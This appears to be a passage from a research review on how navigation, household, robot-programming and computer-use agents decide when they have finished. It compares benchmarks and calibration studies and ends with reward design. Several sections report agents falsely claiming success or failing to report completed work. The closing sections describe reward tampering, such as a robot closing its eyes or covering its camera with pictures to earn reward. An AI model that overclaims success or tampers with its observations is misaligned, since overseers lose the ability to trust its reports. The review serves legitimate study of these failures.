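- **Commitment:** the agent saw the goal, approached it and went past.
- **Last mile:** the agent got stuck near the goal.

The commitment failures may have come from the agent's reward rather than from errors of perception. The agent also earned reward for visiting new places, so if it found the goal early, it could gain by exploring further before it stopped. A second agent, trained only on the reward for success, often stopped with no goal in sight. In difficult episodes, its estimate of future reward fell close to 0, and small errors could push the estimate below 0, which made stopping seem better than continuing.

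Many newer systems combine a map with an object detector, and their most common stopping error is accepting the wrong object. The table covers VLFM, as tested in *CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026); PreNav, from *Decide Before You Move* (2026); *PSG-Nav* (2026); and a real robot, from *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026).

| System | Share of failures: accepted a wrong object | Share of failures: goal missed or time ran out |
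|---|---|---|
| VLFM | 53% | 38% (detected the goal, then rejected or lost it) |
| PreNav | 40% | 17% (never detected the goal) |
| PSG-Nav | 38% | 22% (came near the goal but did not recognise it) |
| Real robot | 42% | 39% (ran out of time) |

The last column mixes different kinds of failure, so it can't be used for a ranking. PreNav's success depended almost entirely on detection. In 421 of its 422 successful episodes, its final estimate of the target's position was within 1 m of a real target.

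*Dual-Layer Semantic-Spatial Belief Mapping for Aerial Object Goal Navigation* (2026) reports that a drone chose to stop in 51% of episodes, and only 42% of those stops were correct. The drone could identify the target with high confidence while still outside the success radius, so it also needed to judge its distance from the target correctly.

Evaluations sometimes record a correct stop as an error. Liu and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark could reject a stop at a couch because the benchmark labeled it "sofa". After they merged equivalent names and removed the 23% of episodes with missing or wrong labels, the measured success rate of LightNav-0, the strongest earlier system they tested, rose from 47.5% to 60.8%, and their own system's rose from 53.9% to 69.6%.

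### Following route instructions

An agent that follows a written route has to find the doorway or staircase that the instruction describes, and similar ones may be nearby. Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNav*, collected systems' results on R2R-CE, a benchmark with 1,839 test episodes in 11 buildings the agents did not see in training. The table shows six of these systems, including their own, AlphaNav.

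| System | Oracle success | Success | Difference in points | Successes as a share of oracle successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 49.1% | 37.4% | 11.7 | 76% |
| StreamVLN | 62.5% | 52.8% | 9.7 | 84% |
| AlphaNav | 62.2% | 53.3% | 8.9 | 86% |
| DualVLN | 70.7% | 64.3% | 6.4 | 91% |
| JOP-VLN | 76.4% | 69.9% | 6.5 | 91% |
| Efficient-VLN v2 | 78.2% | 73.2% | 5.0 | 94% |

The best systems reach the goal area more often and are also more likely to stop there. But the gap between how often an agent reaches the area and how often it stops there does not count most of AlphaNav's wrong stops. Averaged over three training runs, AlphaNav entered the 3 m radius and still failed in 8.9% of episodes, while in 34.0% it stopped without having been within the radius at any decision.

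At each decision, AlphaNav estimates the probability that it is within 2 m of the goal, and it stops when this passes 0.9. When it stopped, the estimate averaged 0.955, but the agent was within 2 m only 45% of the time and within 3 m only 56% of the time. Repeated checks may be part of the reason, because the agent makes about 26 decisions per episode and each one is another chance to stop on an estimate that is too high.

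Karim and colleagues then replaced parts of one trained model with a program that had access to the true state. The program could steer along the shortest path, stop within 1.5 m of the goal, or do both.

| | AlphaNav decides when to stop | Program decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| **AlphaNav chooses the route** | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| **Program chooses the route** | 84.6% | 99.7% |

Perfect stopping added 18.9 points, more than twice this model's 8.6-point gap between oracle success and success, because agents that would have stopped too early could continue. But it also counted agents as successful when they had lost the route and later reached the goal by chance, which the 2018 rule was meant to prevent. A correct route added even more. AlphaNav's own stopping decisions worked much better on the correct route, so many of its wrong stops probably followed a wrong turn.

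A smaller difference between oracle success and success does not always mean better stopping. When Karim and colleagues raised the stopping threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 and changed how the agent stored past images, success rose from 49.3% to 53.6%. The difference also nearly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points, because the agent travelled further and entered more goal areas.

General-purpose models can also follow routes without navigation training. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 episodes where a program also had to approve each stop. The program approved 21 stops, of which 18 were correct and three were between 3.04 and 4.07 m from the goal. The other 29 episodes ran out of actions, eight of them inside the goal radius, including one where the agent was 0.68 m from the goal and still trying to move forward. The reported success rate of 52% includes these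 eight episodes. Under the 2018 rule, it would be 36%.

In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, which used a different set-up, the same model nearly always stopped by itself. In each run, it failed only one to three times after entering the goal radius. In one of these failures, it took a fire extinguisher beside a doorway as its landmark and stopped 12.3 m from the goal, though it completed the same task in two other runs. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026), which also builds on a language model, reports that its agent entered the goal area and then left it in 9.6% of 1,800 trials on six benchmarks. These trials made up about a quarter of its failures.

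### Ways to reduce stopping errors

AlphaNav's success rate barely changed with the threshold, staying between 51.6% and 53.3% at every value from 0.6 to 0.9. A version trained with more weight on difficult stopping decisions had about half the calibration error but stopped more than 5 m from the goal just as often. Most decisions happen far from the goal and are easy, so a model can improve its average calibration without improving the few decisions that end an episode.

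A second check can help more. Wu and colleagues built CLOSER, which takes over when an object detector reports a possible target. A vision-language model labels up to four views of the object as "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and a small network combines these judgements. If the result is "uncertain", a separate controller moves the agent closer, using only the object's outline and a depth image. The table shows what each part contributed when the researchers added it to VLFM.

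| Stopping rule | Success | Stopped at a wrong object | Rejected or lost a real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM's own rule | 63.6% | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Second check by GPT-4o-mini, "yes" or "no" only | 64.9% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| CLOSER with "uncertain", but no approach controller | 65.3% | 8.7% | 15.1% |
| Full CLOSER | 66.1% | 6.4% | 9.3% |

Without the approach controller, the agent made fewer wrong stops but missed more real targets, because it often moved on before getting a better view. With the controller, the agent decided correctly about 84% of the uncertain objects, compared with 62% when it walked straight towards them and 32% when it turned on the spot.

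CLOSER removed more than half of the stopping errors, a drop of 17.5 points, but success rose by only 2.5 points. Many of the episodes in which it prevented a wrong stop failed later, when the agent ran out of time or hit something. Across eight navigation systems and three sets of buildings, the average gain was 3.6 points. Some objects remained hard to tell apart even from close up. When the detector reported a sofa as a bed, the agent still accepted it 35% of the time, down from 79% with the detector alone.

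*ERA* (2026) suggests that a better estimate of the target's position can matter more than a final check. Removing its whole verification system lowered success from 70.1% to 67.6%. Removing only the part that corrects the target's estimated position as new images arrive lowered it by 1.9 points, while removing only the final checks before stopping lowered it by 0.3 points.

Liu and colleagues instead trained a separate perception model to write the text about visible objects and distance that had helped their policy so much. This model and the policy together form the system that reached 69.6% on the corrected benchmark. Once within 0.25 m of the goal, the system succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 80% for LightNav-0. The same policy reached 91.6% when given the true text from the simulator, so most of the system's failures come from errors in the perception model's text. A single model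 trained both to write the text and to choose the actions navigated worse than the two separate models.

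## Do agents built on language models know when they have finished?

When a navigation agent stops, it signals only that it has finished. An agent built on a language model can also describe what it has achieved, report failure or estimate its chance of success. In 2026, several teams compared such accounts with the true state.

Four of the experiments took place in simulation. The VIGIL test in *Done, But Not Sure* requires a final report from an agent that sees only first-person images. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to judge their progress throughout household tasks while the simulator made some of their actions fail. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs for a two-armed robot and then state whether they had succeeded. In the household tasks of *SCOPER*, the agent chooses each step and a program carries it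 out.

| Experiment | Size | Information the agent receives | What the agent declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Done, But Not Sure* | 20 models, 1,000 episodes | One first-person image per step | A final report, such as "success" or "closed" |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 models, 100 tasks | A first-person image, with text records of its own state and of visible objects | Judgements with a confidence before, during and after the task |
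| Lyu and colleagues | 9 set-ups, 25 tasks with 3 attempts each | Images from several cameras, contact readings and the result of each motion | A final claim of success or failure |
| *SCOPER* | 10 models, 870 tasks | Images from along its route and from before and after each manipulation | A stop action |

### Completed but not reported

Each VIGIL episode takes place in a simulated house. At every step the agent receives one colour image and the text of its last 20 turns, but no earlier images and no feedback on whether its actions worked. There are eight kinds of task. In the simplest, the agent must click on a visible object, walk up to an object, find one that is out of view, or report whether a device is on or a door is open. The others combine such steps, for example finding a fridge and opening it. The agent has between 5 and 40 steps, depending on the task, and must end the episode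 with a report.

VIGIL gives two scores. The completion score is the share of episodes in which the true state meets the goal at the end. The benchmark score counts only completed episodes in which the agent also reported correctly. When the task is to answer a question about a door or device, the agent has nothing to change, so the completion score requires only that the object is visible at the end.

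The table shows eight of the ten models that *Done, But Not Sure* analyses in detail.

| Model | Completed | Completed and correctly reported | Completed tasks with no report | Episodes with a false success report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 0.7% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 15.4% | 16.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking mode | 30.7% | 26.4% | 6.8% | 26.0% |
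| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 6.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 42.3% | 15.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 50.4% | 4.9% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of tasks, but Doubao's benchmark score was more than twice as high. InternVL did not report half of the tasks it completed, and after meeting the goal it mostly kept moving around the house. If it had reported "success" at the end of every episode, it would have scored 29.1%, even though "success" is a wrong answer to every question about a door or device. Always reporting "success" would have lowered the scores of eight of the ten models.

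When agents reported correctly, they did so an average of only 0.9 to 1.9 steps after first meeting the goal, so slow recognition does not seem to be the problem.

A small difference between the two scores can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 completed so few tasks that it had few chances to leave one unreported, so the difference is only 4.1 points, but it falsely claimed success in 65% of all episodes. The gap between oracle success and success has the same weakness in navigation.

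An agent can answer questions about doors and devices just by looking. In episodes that ended with the object in view, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly 95% of the time, GPT-5.4 78% and Claude Sonnet 4 62%. Guessing would give about 50%. The scoring is strict. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 4 turned away from a closed microwave and then reported it as closed, but the evaluator counted this as a false report because the microwave was not visible at the end.

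### A wrong judgement or a way to leave

Across the ten models, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made zero progress, meaning it had not moved closer to its target, changed any relevant object or met any other part of the goal. An agent can act and still score zero, for example by clicking the wrong object.

*Done, But Not Sure* acknowledges that VIGIL cannot show whether an agent that falsely reports success has misjudged its progress or is ending the task in the model's default way, because the agent behaves the same way in both cases. Training that rewards claims of success could produce either.

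The models could also report "fail", but they rarely did so correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Doubao, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Qwen models each correctly reported failure in about 1% of episodes, although they failed to complete between 42% and 75% of their tasks. GPT-5.4 correctly reported failure in 11% of episodes. The 1% and 11% figures come from subtracting the correct completion reports and the false reports from all reports.

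Warning agents not to infer success from an attempted action or a plausible-looking scene made little difference. When the researchers removed these warnings from the standard instructions for 20 open-weight set-ups, benchmark scores changed by at most 4.8 points.

The researchers also tested whether false and missing reports were a side effect of agents getting stuck. After each action, they told the agent whether it had been too far away to touch the object and whether something had blocked its path. The agent cannot tell from these signals whether it has met its goal, although it can infer that an action failed if it was too far away. The table gives the changes in percentage points and counts wrong answers, such as "open" for a closed door, as false reports.

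| Model | Completed | Completed and correctly reported | False reports | Out of steps with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Gemini correctly reported nearly all of its extra completions. InternVL got stuck less often, but it still ran out of steps without reporting in about two thirds of episodes. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports and worked for an average of 10.8 steps, up from 6.8, but its benchmark score hardly rose. It carried on when told that an action had failed, which suggests that some of its earlier false reports were misjudgements. The feedback may also have given it something else to try before it ended the episode with its usual report.

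### Progress that did not happen

Yang and colleagues largely ruled out default exits as an explanation, because their agents had to judge their own progress in every round and then continue the task. Tasks ranged from waving to mopping up a stain and then sitting down. The simulator could leave a door shut after the agent tried to open it, stop the agent short of its target, make it drop what it was holding or turn the lights back on. These faults averaged slightly less than one per run, and about half of the 800 runs had none.

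In each round, the agent listed the requirements it had met so far and predicted which ones it would have met by the end. It also classified the effect of its last action as progress, no change, or regression, meaning that a condition that had held before no longer did.

Late in a task, all eight models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that judging progress becomes harder as a task goes on. At the start, an agent is usually right if it reports that it has done nothing, but later it has to check whether each new action has worked and whether earlier results still hold.

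The models recognised real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed and often missed regressions. One agent dropped its bread because of a fault, then concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread. Another agent correctly reported progress when it picked up a mop, but reported no change when a fault made it drop the mop. It gave a confidence of 99% both times.

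These agents received text as well as images. The text listed their position, posture, hunger and anything they were holding, along with the location and state of each visible object. In the bread example, the agent's hunger had not changed, and the bread was visible on the floor. The agent had this evidence but did not use it correctly, so not every error in this experiment was one of perception.

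Agents made many false progress reports because they lost track of what the task required. One agent that had to eat bread ate an eggplant and reported progress with 96% confidence. Actions on the wrong object accounted for 71% of the false progress reports by GPT-6 Luna and 67% of those by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-6.1 Terra more often chose the right object but reported progress before it had met the exact condition. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the eight tested models, sort these errors, so some may be misclassified.

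A mistake about one step could also spread to the agent's forecast. When an agent falsely reported progress and changed its forecast at the same time, its expected completion rose by 30.6 points on average, while its forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

*SCOPER* also suggests that agents are weak at judging the effects of their actions. Telling its agents whether their last action had worked raised success by 6.8 to 12.4 points. Giving them the true states and relations of all visible objects added only 2.1 to 3.6 points. This smaller gain does not show that the models see objects well, because knowing whether an action worked bears more directly on the agent's next choice.

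Between 30% and 55% of failed episodes in this experiment ended because the agent stopped too early, and the rest ran out of steps. Agents also met the goal without noticing, or met it and then undid it. If a program had stopped each episode when the agent first met the goal, the success rate would have risen by 9.0 to 11.7 percentage points.

*SCOPER* then introduces an agent that keeps a list of open requirements and compares images from before and after each action. It also limits how often the agent explores the same room or retries a failed action. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, this design raised success from about 19% to 37% and cut early stops by 18.6 points. Without the limits, early stops fell just as much, but 56% of episodes ran out of steps because the agent kept exploring and checking. The full design helped GPT-6 Astra less, adding 4.8 points to a success rate of 42.1%. People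 solved 95.4% of the tasks.

### Claims of success and failure in robot programs

Agents in CodeActionBench have better evidence because they can request new images and read contact sensors. They write and revise programs for tasks such as stacking blocks or hanging a mug on a rack. An agent that thinks it has finished, or that cannot continue, calls a "done" function and states whether it succeeded. A program then checks the outcome in the simulator without telling the agent the result.

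Lyu and colleagues call a false claim of success an overclaim and a false claim of failure an underclaim. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and passes on its commands. The table shows the three most successful combinations.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
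| Underclaims among successful attempts | 1 of 55 | 0 of 37 | 1 of 34 |
| Overclaims among failed attempts | 3 of 20 | 13 of 38 | 11 of 41 |
| Failures correctly reported | 14 of 20 | 14 of 38 | 12 of 41 |
| Failures with no claim | 3 of 20 | 11 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Claims of success that were right | 54 of 57 | 36 of 49 | 30 of 41 |

When GPT-6 Astra claimed success, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude Opus 5 in either harness. But GPT-6 Astra failed only 20 times, so its true overclaim rate could plausibly lie between about 3% and 38%, a range that includes both of Claude Opus 5's rates. GPT-6 Astra also ran in a harness that no other model used.

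The nine combinations failed in 491 of 675 attempts. In 345 of these failures the agent made no claim, usually because it had reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time. In the other 146, the agents claimed success 74 times (overclaims) and admitted failure 72 times. Underclaims, in which an agent reported failure after succeeding, were very rare, with only two in all attempts. An agent can look honest only because it seldom makes a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 made just one overclaim, but it gave no verdict in 70 of its 75 attempts.

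Agents reported their failures far more often here than in VIGIL. Newer models, better evidence and the requirement to choose between success and failure could all have contributed, but the two experiments do not separate these causes.

GPT-6 Astra's decisions to stop were less reliable in *SCOPER*. It succeeded in 42.1% of tasks and stopped too early in about 17%, so roughly 71% of its stops were correct. Some of the early stops may have been attempts to give up rather than claims of success. Many of these tasks depend on something the instruction leaves out, such as which dishes are dirty. When the researchers replaced every image with a black one, GPT-6 Astra carried out 41.5% of the actions in a reference solution but succeeded in only 6.1% of tasks. It could infer much of the procedure from the instruction, but it needed images to find out what the scene required.

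### Agents that operate computers

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, collected 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave to a computer-use agent over three weeks of everyday work. The agent ran on GPT-5, and they later repeated the commands with four other models. Each model received screenshots and a text description of the on-screen controls.

GPT-5 carried out 52.5% of the commands in full and another 431 in part. In 17.6% of the partial cases, it either stopped too early or carried on or repeated itself to no effect. Across all five models, the figure was 19.1%. One agent created a new Excel sheet, then kept adding sheets instead of declaring that it was done. Another, asked to save a Word file as a PDF, opened the export menu and chose the format but never pressed the final "Save" button.

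False success reports are also common. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found in *CURA* that an agent based on Qwen3.7-Plus claimed success at the end of 64 of its 71 failed desktop tasks, and never claimed success on 23 of the 290 tasks it solved. It never used its separate action for declaring failure in about 9,100 calls. During one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible but ended the run by calling "done". This looks more like a default way to end a run than a mistaken judgement that the task was complete, although the agent may have revised its assessment in between. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that runs several agents in parallel, which claimed success in 111 of its 125 failures and either declared failure or ran out of budget in the other 14.

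In *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the agent turns the instruction into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen at the end. It can stop only when it has found evidence for every condition and a separate call to the same model agrees. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system completed 71.7% of tasks with this check and 68.8% without it. Some requirements leave no visible trace, so the agent has to look for an indirect sign, which may be inadequate. The separate call may also repeat the agent's mistakes, because both use the same model.

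### Confidence and calibration

To decide whether to stop or check again, an agent needs an accurate estimate of the probability that it has met its goal. Its estimates are well calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that judgements made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured the expected calibration error. They sorted judgements into ten bands by confidence, found the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more judgements.

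When the models judged after a task which requirements they had met, their calibration errors ranged from 9.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 35.4 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the error was overconfidence. In the lamp example, where a correct declaration gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one −2, an agent that reports a confidence of 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.7 for declaring success, based on that confidence. If it is right in only 60% of such cases, its average reward is −0.2.

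Overconfident estimates can still help identify doubtful judgements. The models' confidence in these final judgements separated right ones from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.86. Developers can also correct much of the overconfidence afterwards. For each model, Yang and colleagues fitted a simple formula that stretches or shifts the model's stated probabilities, then tested it on other tasks. The error on final judgements fell from 35.4 to 13.9 points for DeepSeek and from 33.1 to 9.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

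A well-calibrated agent knows how often it is wrong, but it may not be able to tell which actions to check again. After correction, Gemini's judgements about the effects of its actions had a calibration error of only 0.03 points, because the correction formula gave nearly all of them the same probability, which was close to Gemini's overall accuracy. Before correction, Gemini's confidence ranked right judgements above wrong ones no better than chance within a single run.

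Agents do not always estimate their success better after finishing a task than before starting it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than an ordinary review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Agents gave the best-calibrated estimates when told to look for bugs in the work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a possible reason, which is that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to instead of criticising it.

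Yang and colleagues report results more favourable to hindsight. All eight of their models judged the outcome more accurately after a task than before it. In five of the eight models, confidence also distinguished right judgements from wrong ones better after the task. Their agents received observations of the scene throughout the task, which may have given them more information than a review of their own work would have.

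Training can improve calibration too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents trained to state their confidence at every step of a text-based household game, with each statement scored against the final outcome of the attempt. Their calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and they completed as many tasks as before. Most of the gain came from the agents recognising at the start which tasks they would fail. They were worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which an agent needs to do when deciding whether to stop. The probes of coding agents' hidden states had the same weakness.

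### Newer and larger models

Several of these results concern models that have since been superseded. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all tested in VIGIL, have successors, and Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025. Kodandaram and colleagues used GPT-5 and other models of its generation. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also have newer versions. Yang and colleagues tested the most recent set, which includes GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Opus model.

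The experiments use different tasks and interfaces, so comparing results across them does not isolate the effect of a newer model. Comparisons within one experiment show newer models improving on some measures but not all. In VIGIL, Qwen3.6-27B completed more tasks than its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B, and falsely reported success in 16.5% of episodes, compared with 21.9%. But it left more of its completed tasks unreported, 15.4% compared with 10.7%. In CodeActionBench, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a verdict in only 21 of 75 attempts, and nine of those verdicts were overclaims. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two months later, gave 72 verdicts, of which three were overclaims, though in a different harness.

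Larger models are not reliably better at reporting whether they have finished. Qwen3-VL-32B completed more VIGIL tasks than the 8-billion-parameter version (39.2% compared with 26.8%) but had a lower benchmark score (18.9% compared with 25.3%). Qwen3.5-27B completed almost the same share of tasks as a version with 397 billion parameters and reported correctly more often. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 acted more successfully and judged their progress more accurately than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, higher-tier models from the same families.

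Letting a model reason at length before it acts can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In thinking mode, Qwen3-VL-32B failed to report 6.8% of the VIGIL tasks it completed, compared with 42.3% without it, but its false success reports rose from 15.3% to 26.0% of episodes. Overall, its benchmark score rose even though it completed fewer tasks.

An agent's claims of success, like a detector's verdicts, are more likely to be true if it fails less often, even if it is no better at recognising failure. The agent studied by Kumar and colleagues claimed success in 90% of its failures, but 81% of its claims were true because it solved most of its tasks. A smaller model solved only 32% of the same tasks, and 45% of its claims were true. The share of failures that an agent admits is therefore a better test of whether it can recognise failure than the share of its claims that are true.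 In CodeActionBench, GPT-6 Astra admitted 70% of its failures, about twice the share for Claude Opus 5.

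## What does an agent learn when reward and true state come apart?

Some of the false success reports by language models may result from how the models were rewarded in training. What an agent learns about its goal depends on the information used to compute its reward. Designers can compute the reward from the true state, the agent's own observations or another observer's.

| Source of the reward | What training favours | How it can fail |
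|---|---|---|
| True state, hidden from the agent | Following visible cues that went with success in training | The cue appears in a new setting without the goal |
| The agent's own observations | Making the observations look right | The agent avoids or hides evidence of failure |
| Another observer's partial view | Making the result look right to that observer | The observer accepts unfinished work |

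### Reward from the true state

When a simulator computes reward from the true state, the agent cannot earn it by fooling a camera. But the policy still receives only observations, so it can learn only which observable cues accompany reward. Suppose a lamp is around a corner, out of the agent's sight, and its switch clicks whenever the lamp comes on. In training, an agent that declares success after a click is always right. If somebody later removes the bulb, the switch still clicks and the agent wrongly declares success.

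Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this kind of failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end, even though the coin was in plain view. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that cannot see its goal must rely on indirect cues, which makes the same mistake harder to avoid.

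The raw success rate can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

An agent's policy and its critic, which estimates future reward, can also learn different wrong cues. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When they let the agent pass through the wall at the end, it did so all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, even past the wall that the critic had learned to value. A developer who used this critic to detect success would have misjudged both the goal and the agent's behaviour.

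More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few levels that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one may not be enough to teach an agent the right one. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese, which is in the top-left corner in all but a fraction α of training levels. If total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. When α is 0.01, this policy's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, and training may never get closer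 than that. In the paper's experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the wrong goal until the share of levels that exposed the difference reached about 10% in two environments and about 1% in another.

The proposed remedy is to train more on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent earns. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is outside the corner, so it trains on more of those levels. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels were informative. But the method needs an accurate estimate of the best achievable reward. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version with poor estimates did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, which a simulator can supply more easily than a camera can.

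Researchers cannot yet say in general which cue an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour in 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more popular of two objects in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. When an agent later trained on a different object, it often kept some preference for the features of the old one.

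*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) describes limited training as leaving the agent with a kind of partial observability. Even if its observations show the whole scene, the agent does not know which of several environments consistent with its experience it is in. In CoinRun, the reward could come from the coin or from the right-hand wall. An agent that allowed for both possibilities could collect the coin on its way to the wall, but standard training tends to produce a policy that acts as if only one were true.

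### Reward from the agent's own observations

Outside simulation, designers often cannot measure the true state and have to compute reward from the agent's sensor readings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this problem "partially observed goals". Its example is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing few messes and can earn a high reward by closing its eyes.

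Suppose the robot sees four messes and can clean one per step, and no new ones appear. After each of ten steps, it receives a penalty of 1 for every mess it sees. If it cleans, it sees three messes after the first step, then two, one and none, so its total reward is −(3 + 2 + 1) = −6. If it closes its eyes at once and does nothing, its total is 0. Closing its eyes is the best policy under this reward, although all four messes remain.

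The designer could instead base the penalty on the expected number of messes given the robot's history. If the robot closes its eyes, its history still includes four messes and no cleaning, so its penalty is 4 at every step, for a total of −40.

| Policy | Penalty for messes seen | Penalty for expected messes | Penalty for actual messes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean one mess per step | −6 | −6 | −6 |
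| Close its eyes and do nothing | 0 | −40 | −40 |

The choice of reward also determines whether the robot looks for more work. Suppose it has cleaned all four messes after four steps, and a closed cupboard, which takes one step to open, has a 50% chance of containing two more. If it does contain them, the robot sees two messes after opening it, one after the next step and then none. Under the penalty for messes seen, opening the cupboard has an expected reward of −1.5, while leaving it shut earns 0.

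Under the penalty for expected messes, a shut cupboard counts as one mess on average, so leaving it shut for the last six steps earns −6. The robot should open it instead, because it can then clean up whatever it finds, which still gives an expected reward of −1.5.

Other simple changes to the reward do not solve the problem. Amodei and colleagues point out that capping the reward would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. Rewarding the robot for each mess it cleans would give it a reason to make more messes.

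### Why the expected true reward preserves the objective

Let b be the agent's belief given its history h, and let R(s, a) be the true reward. The expected true reward for taking action a is

r(h, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

Replacing R with r leaves every policy's expected total reward unchanged. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any policy that chooses actions from the history, and consider all the episodes in which it has the same history h and takes the same action a at step t.
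2. The policy chose a without any information about the true state beyond h. The states in these episodes therefore occur with the probabilities b(s), and their average true reward is r(h, a).
3. Averaging over all histories and actions, weighted by how often the policy produces them, gives the same expected reward at step t whether one uses R or r.
4. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up the steps gives the same expected total.

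Since this holds for every policy, the same policies are best under both rewards. The argument is the same in the cleaning example, except that the history has to include the latest observation because the penalty depends on the state after the action. Murphy's belief-weighted target for the satisfaction model applies the same principle to goal status.

The two rewards are equal only on average. While the cupboard is shut, the expected penalty is 1 per step, but the actual penalty is either 0 or 2.

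b is difficult to compute. Amodei and colleagues note that the equivalent reward often involves complicated long-term dependencies, which makes it too hard to use in practice. The designer needs to know how the room changes and how the camera works, including that closed eyes produce a dark image however dirty the room is. A designer who knew all this would have much less need to train the agent.

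An incorrect model can bring the original problem back. Suppose the model wrongly gives each unseen mess a 50% chance of disappearing at every step. After the robot closes its eyes, the expected number of messes falls from four to two, then one, then a half. The robot's total expected penalty over ten steps is about 4, less than the 6 it would get for cleaning.

### Conditions for belief-based rewards

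*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses agents that change the information their reward depends on. In its example, an agent on a grid earns reward for diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can also stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera. The agent earns the most reward by covering its view with pictures and then walking to the goal area.

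If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep the view clear, because it may need to see where it is going. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes that reason. The robot in the ten-step example no longer needed to see, so it lost nothing by closing its eyes.

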